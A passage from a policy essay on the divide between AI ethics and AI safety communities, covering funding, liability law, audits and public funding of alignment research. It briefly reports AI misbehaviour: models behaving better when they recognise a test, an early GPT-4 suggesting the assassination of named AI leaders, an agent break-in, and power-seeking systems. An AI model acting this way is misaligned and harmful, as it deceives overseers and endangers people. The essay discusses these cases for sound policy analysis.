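The available grant figures don't suggest that warnings about extinction deprived the critics of funding. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave $1.1 million over two years, about 65 per cent more per year. In October 2025, ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities. Earlier that year, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risk, had offered $40 million for technical safety research. These donors had different priorities from the start, so if Open Philanthropy had spent less on alignment research, the money probably would not have gone to DAIR.

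Governments have also addressed both current harms and catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangers from the most powerful models. California passed its companion-chatbot law and its law on catastrophic risks in the same 2025 session. Congress passed no general AI law that year, but it required websites to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a request.

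The critics have better evidence from Britain. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The government did choose some subjects over others, though the institute also took on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms.

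None of these cases shows what would have happened without the extinction debate. Grants can take months to approve, and ChatGPT's success increased interest in almost every AI topic. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023, but they might have risen faster if newspapers had written less about extinction.

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, whose author belongs to the safety community, argues that industry has far more influence than either group. It counts thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta in the United States and cites a finding that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Industry has since increased its spending, including through Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support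 candidates who oppose strict AI rules.

The size of the industry's lobby suggests that the two smaller groups both lose more to the companies than to each other, though they may still compete. Companies can also use either concern to dismiss the other. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wanted less attention to "speculative future risks" and more to current problems, such as detecting AI-generated content.

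### Separate research communities

A division between safety and ethics researchers could matter even if they don't compete for money, because each group may have knowledge the other needs. Roytburg and Miller, who found that most collaboration stays inside one field, also measured how often chains of co-authors link the two fields. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random. The two fields are therefore more separate than they would be by chance, though not enormously so.

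The study also warns that the connection between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when the field labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so almost any subject with a few very prolific authors would look much the same. The study can't show whether people in one field read the other's papers.

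### Finding the safer design

In many American courts, a claimant who alleges a design defect must point to a reasonable alternative design. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the existence of a feasible, safer architecture is evidence of a defect in the one the company sold. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) expects "very little sympathy" for developers who neglect available precautions, such as checking a system for race and gender bias. On this view, each safety method researchers publish makes it easier to sue a company that ignores it.

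Using the method in court is harder. Suppose a claimant's expert relies on Shapira and colleagues' proposal to penalise a chatbot during training for agreeing with false beliefs. OpenAI could reply that nobody has shown the penalty works on ChatGPT without making it worse at other things. To answer, the expert would have to retrain OpenAI's model, which would require a court order and a lot of computing power. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) warns that proving an alternative design can be a huge and sometimes unfeasible burden for victims. Many parties may have contributed to the system, including data collectors, annotators and the makers of the final product.

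The developer is best placed to look for a safer design, but if it rejects one as too expensive, the record of that decision could become the claimant's best evidence. So research by people the developer doesn't employ is especially useful to claimants.

Some legal scholars would remove this dependence by changing the liability rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that "strict" liability for design defects has drifted towards negligence because claimants have to show an alternative design. It considers truly strict liability, which already applies to manufacturing defects, a viable option for AI. A family would then have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, but not how the company should have built the chatbot. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil similarly objects that negligence requires the claimant to identify a reasonable step that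 would have prevented the injury.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) argues against classifying all AI as dangerous just to get around the difficulty of proving fault, because courts have worked out over time which activities deserve strict liability, and because the benefits of AI should count too. If strict liability did apply to all AI, claimants would no longer need alignment research to get compensation, but companies would need it more, since they would have to pay for each injury until someone found a way to prevent it.

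### Who pays to discover unknown faults?

The European development-risk defence protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. A company can't get this protection by failing to look for defects, because the European Court of Justice held in 1997 that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. If an existing test would have revealed that a chatbot encourages delusions, the company is liable even if it never ran the test.

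A company benefits from ignorance under the defence only when finding the fault would take a new kind of test, and inventing such tests is a large part of alignment research. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its chatbot has a hidden fault that would cause $200 million of harm. Inventing a test certain to find the fault would cost $10 million, and repairing it would cost another $30 million.

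| Expected cost | Without the new test | With the new test |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $40 million | $16 million |
| To a company liable for every defect | $40 million | $16 million |
| To a company protected by the defence | $0 | $16 million |

If the defence is available, a company that cares only about money will not invent the test. Shavell showed in 1992 that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about their own risks, while a negligence rule may not. In American law, the duty of care may extend only to fairly easy precautions. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) reports an argument that developers probably have to provide checks for input errors if the checks are simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

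Abolishing the defence wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose five companies' chatbots might each have the fault, and the test costs $60 million to invent. The test would save each company $34 million, or $170 million in all, so it is well worth inventing. But no company would spend $60 million alone to save $34 million, and each would rather wait for a competitor to publish the test. The companies could share the cost, or a government could pay. Abolition would also make companies pay for faults they could not have found, which might keep useful products off the market.

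### A test that a court can apply

Some of the states suing OpenAI reportedly want it to demonstrate alignment before it develops self-improving models. For a narrow fault, a court could at least set a number. Suppose an order allows a chatbot to encourage self-harm in no more than one conversation in a million. Testers would need about three million conversations without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the chatbot complied, because at exactly the permitted rate the chance of seeing no failure would be

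(1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05.

Computers can simulate that many conversations, but the results are useful only if the simulated users resemble real ones and the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. For loss of control, there is no agreed list of situations to test. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) says that large-scale risks are harder to measure than usefulness, partly because they may depend on rare circumstances that developers can't reproduce before release.

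Judges apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day. Such a standard seems workable for an order about precautions, but not for one that requires proof of alignment before development can continue.

Liability avoids this difficulty because a jury considers an injury that has already happened. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives liability the main role. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation exists. But Weil also proposes charging for near misses, which requires estimating the probability of catastrophe, so his proposal needs research too, though of a different kind.

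Researchers may also need the law to specify what a safe system should avoid. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) suggests starting with negative rights, which protect people from interference with such things as their lives or property. A special adjudicating body would decide whether particular actions by AI systems violated these rights. Developers would train their systems to predict the body's decisions and discard any plan it would reject.

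An agent trained this way should rule out a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it is much less clear whether flattery violates anyone's rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky say their proposal is only part of a solution and that they lack the technical method it requires.

### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two communities cooperate through "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law. People agree on a practical measure without having to agree on the reasons for it, as the countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. This makes sense when the practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon.

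Stix and Maas suggest several AI issues that people could agree on for different reasons, including military uses, disinformation and the publication of research that could be misused. One person may support limits on publication because criminals could exploit the research now, while another may worry that it could help someone build a dangerous system later. They cite as a precedent the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. By agreeing on concrete goals, those scientists helped prepare the way for the 1972 arms-control treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, let a public quarrel in 2003 define their field.

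They also explain how such agreements can fail. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may end a debate that would have led to a better policy. Worst of all, the two groups may agree only on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which requires nobody to do anything.

Since then, agreements of this kind have worked best when both sides had a common opponent. Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025, included people worried about children, musicians' voices and catastrophe. Transformer notes that both communities supported the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order. Hawley's bill on AI agents is another example, since he took no position on whether AI could destroy humanity. The two sides find it harder to agree when a measure helps one and hurts the other. Limits on releasing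 powerful models, for example, might prevent misuse but strengthen the largest companies.

Another idea is to settle the dispute with a risk matrix, a chart that companies use to compare dangers by likelihood and impact. People might rate biased hiring software as very likely and moderately harmful, and human extinction as unlikely but as harmful as possible. They could then discuss whether to reduce each risk, tolerate it, transfer it to an insurer or stop the activity that causes it.

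But people have to agree roughly where each risk belongs in the matrix. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, ahead of concentrated power with 23.5 and disinformation with 22.1. The matrix could still help by showing more clearly what people disagree about, though some critics would refuse to take part because they consider choosing which risks to include a political act in itself.

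### Audits and legal protection

Independent audits appeal to both communities, and one audit can cover the concerns of both. Roytburg and Miller want shared tests that check whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups of people fairly. They add that interpretability methods from safety research could help auditors look for bias. Audit results could help a claimant identify a safer design or help a judge decide what to require.

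But an auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem at factories in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. When they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements, the auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI companies are fewer and harder to inspect than factories, but a regulator could copy all three measures.

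Some proposals go further and give legal protection to companies that meet a standard. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-licensed private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. Texas already has a weaker version. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own review and otherwise substantially follow a risk-management framework from NIST, a federal standards agency.

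With such protection, companies might agree to let auditors in, and companies would know in advance what the law requires. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as America's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI, so the protection would weaken the main existing legal check. A company with a certificate would also have little financial reason to look for faults that the standard doesn't mention.

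The obvious objection is that industry would write the standard. Transformer reports that Google proposed copying a phrase from its own ethics guidelines into EU recommendations, and that Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document on how to rewrite the AI Act. A good standard needs companies' knowledge, so excluding them entirely would be a mistake. Rogers' study of medical devices gives a stronger reason for caution, because products became safer after companies could no longer use compliance with the regulator's requirements as a defence. A safer compromise would treat a certificate as evidence of care that a claimant could rebut, and the certificate would not cover faults the company already knew about.

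### Which alignment research needs public money?

Companies already pay for alignment research that makes their products more useful, so public money for the same work may just replace theirs. Guest and colleagues therefore want governments and charities to concentrate on research that reduces large-scale risks. They expect companies to neglect it because competitors may get ahead in the meantime, progress is hard to see, and much of the damage from an accident would fall on other people.

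GPT-4 shows how closely the two kinds of work are related. OpenAI first used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible. Guest and colleagues recount that when a tester of that early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave their names. OpenAI then used RLHF again to make the model less harmful before releasing it. The company paid for both rounds, presumably because such an answer from a public chatbot would have caused a scandal. Public money is more necessary for work on faults that customers and journalists are unlikely to notice.

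Guest and colleagues give examples of such work, including preventing systems from seeking more power than they need, detecting unusual behaviour and deliberately creating misaligned models to study. By the same reasoning, governments should pay for research on present harms that companies have little reason to investigate. In Strauss and colleagues' survey, companies produced almost half of the papers on accuracy, which customers value, but only about 15 per cent of those on medicine. Companies don't neglect everything else, however, and Anthropic has paid for experiments on reward hacking and automated researchers.

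Guest and colleagues also describe ways alignment research could backfire. It may make systems more profitable and so help fund more powerful ones, give people a false sense of security, or help a malicious owner. It may also make a system safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for everyone else, a situation they call a "dangerous valley".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system would earn its developer $2 billion and give its users another $2 billion in benefits. An accident would cost $100 billion, of which the developer could pay only $10 billion.

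| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected payment | Does it release the system? | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 billion | No | $0 |
| 10% | $1 billion | Yes | −$6 billion |
| 2% | $0.2 billion | Yes | +$2 billion |

In this example, research that reduces the chance of an accident from 30 to 10 per cent makes society worse off, because it leads the developer to release the system. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, which would let a regulator block the release until the chance of an accident was low enough. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 billion would have a similar effect, if any insurer would sell it. Without a rule of this kind, government funding for the research might help bring an unsafe product to market.

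Public funding for alignment research has begun on a small scale. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, including Anthropic and Amazon, announced a £15 million fund. Guest and colleagues warn that researchers who mainly want to make AI more powerful may present their work as safety research to get such money, and recommend that outside experts examine applications critically. Governments could also require the researchers they fund to publish any new tests that are safe to share. Companies would then find it harder to argue that a fault was undiscoverable, and claimants could use the tests in court.
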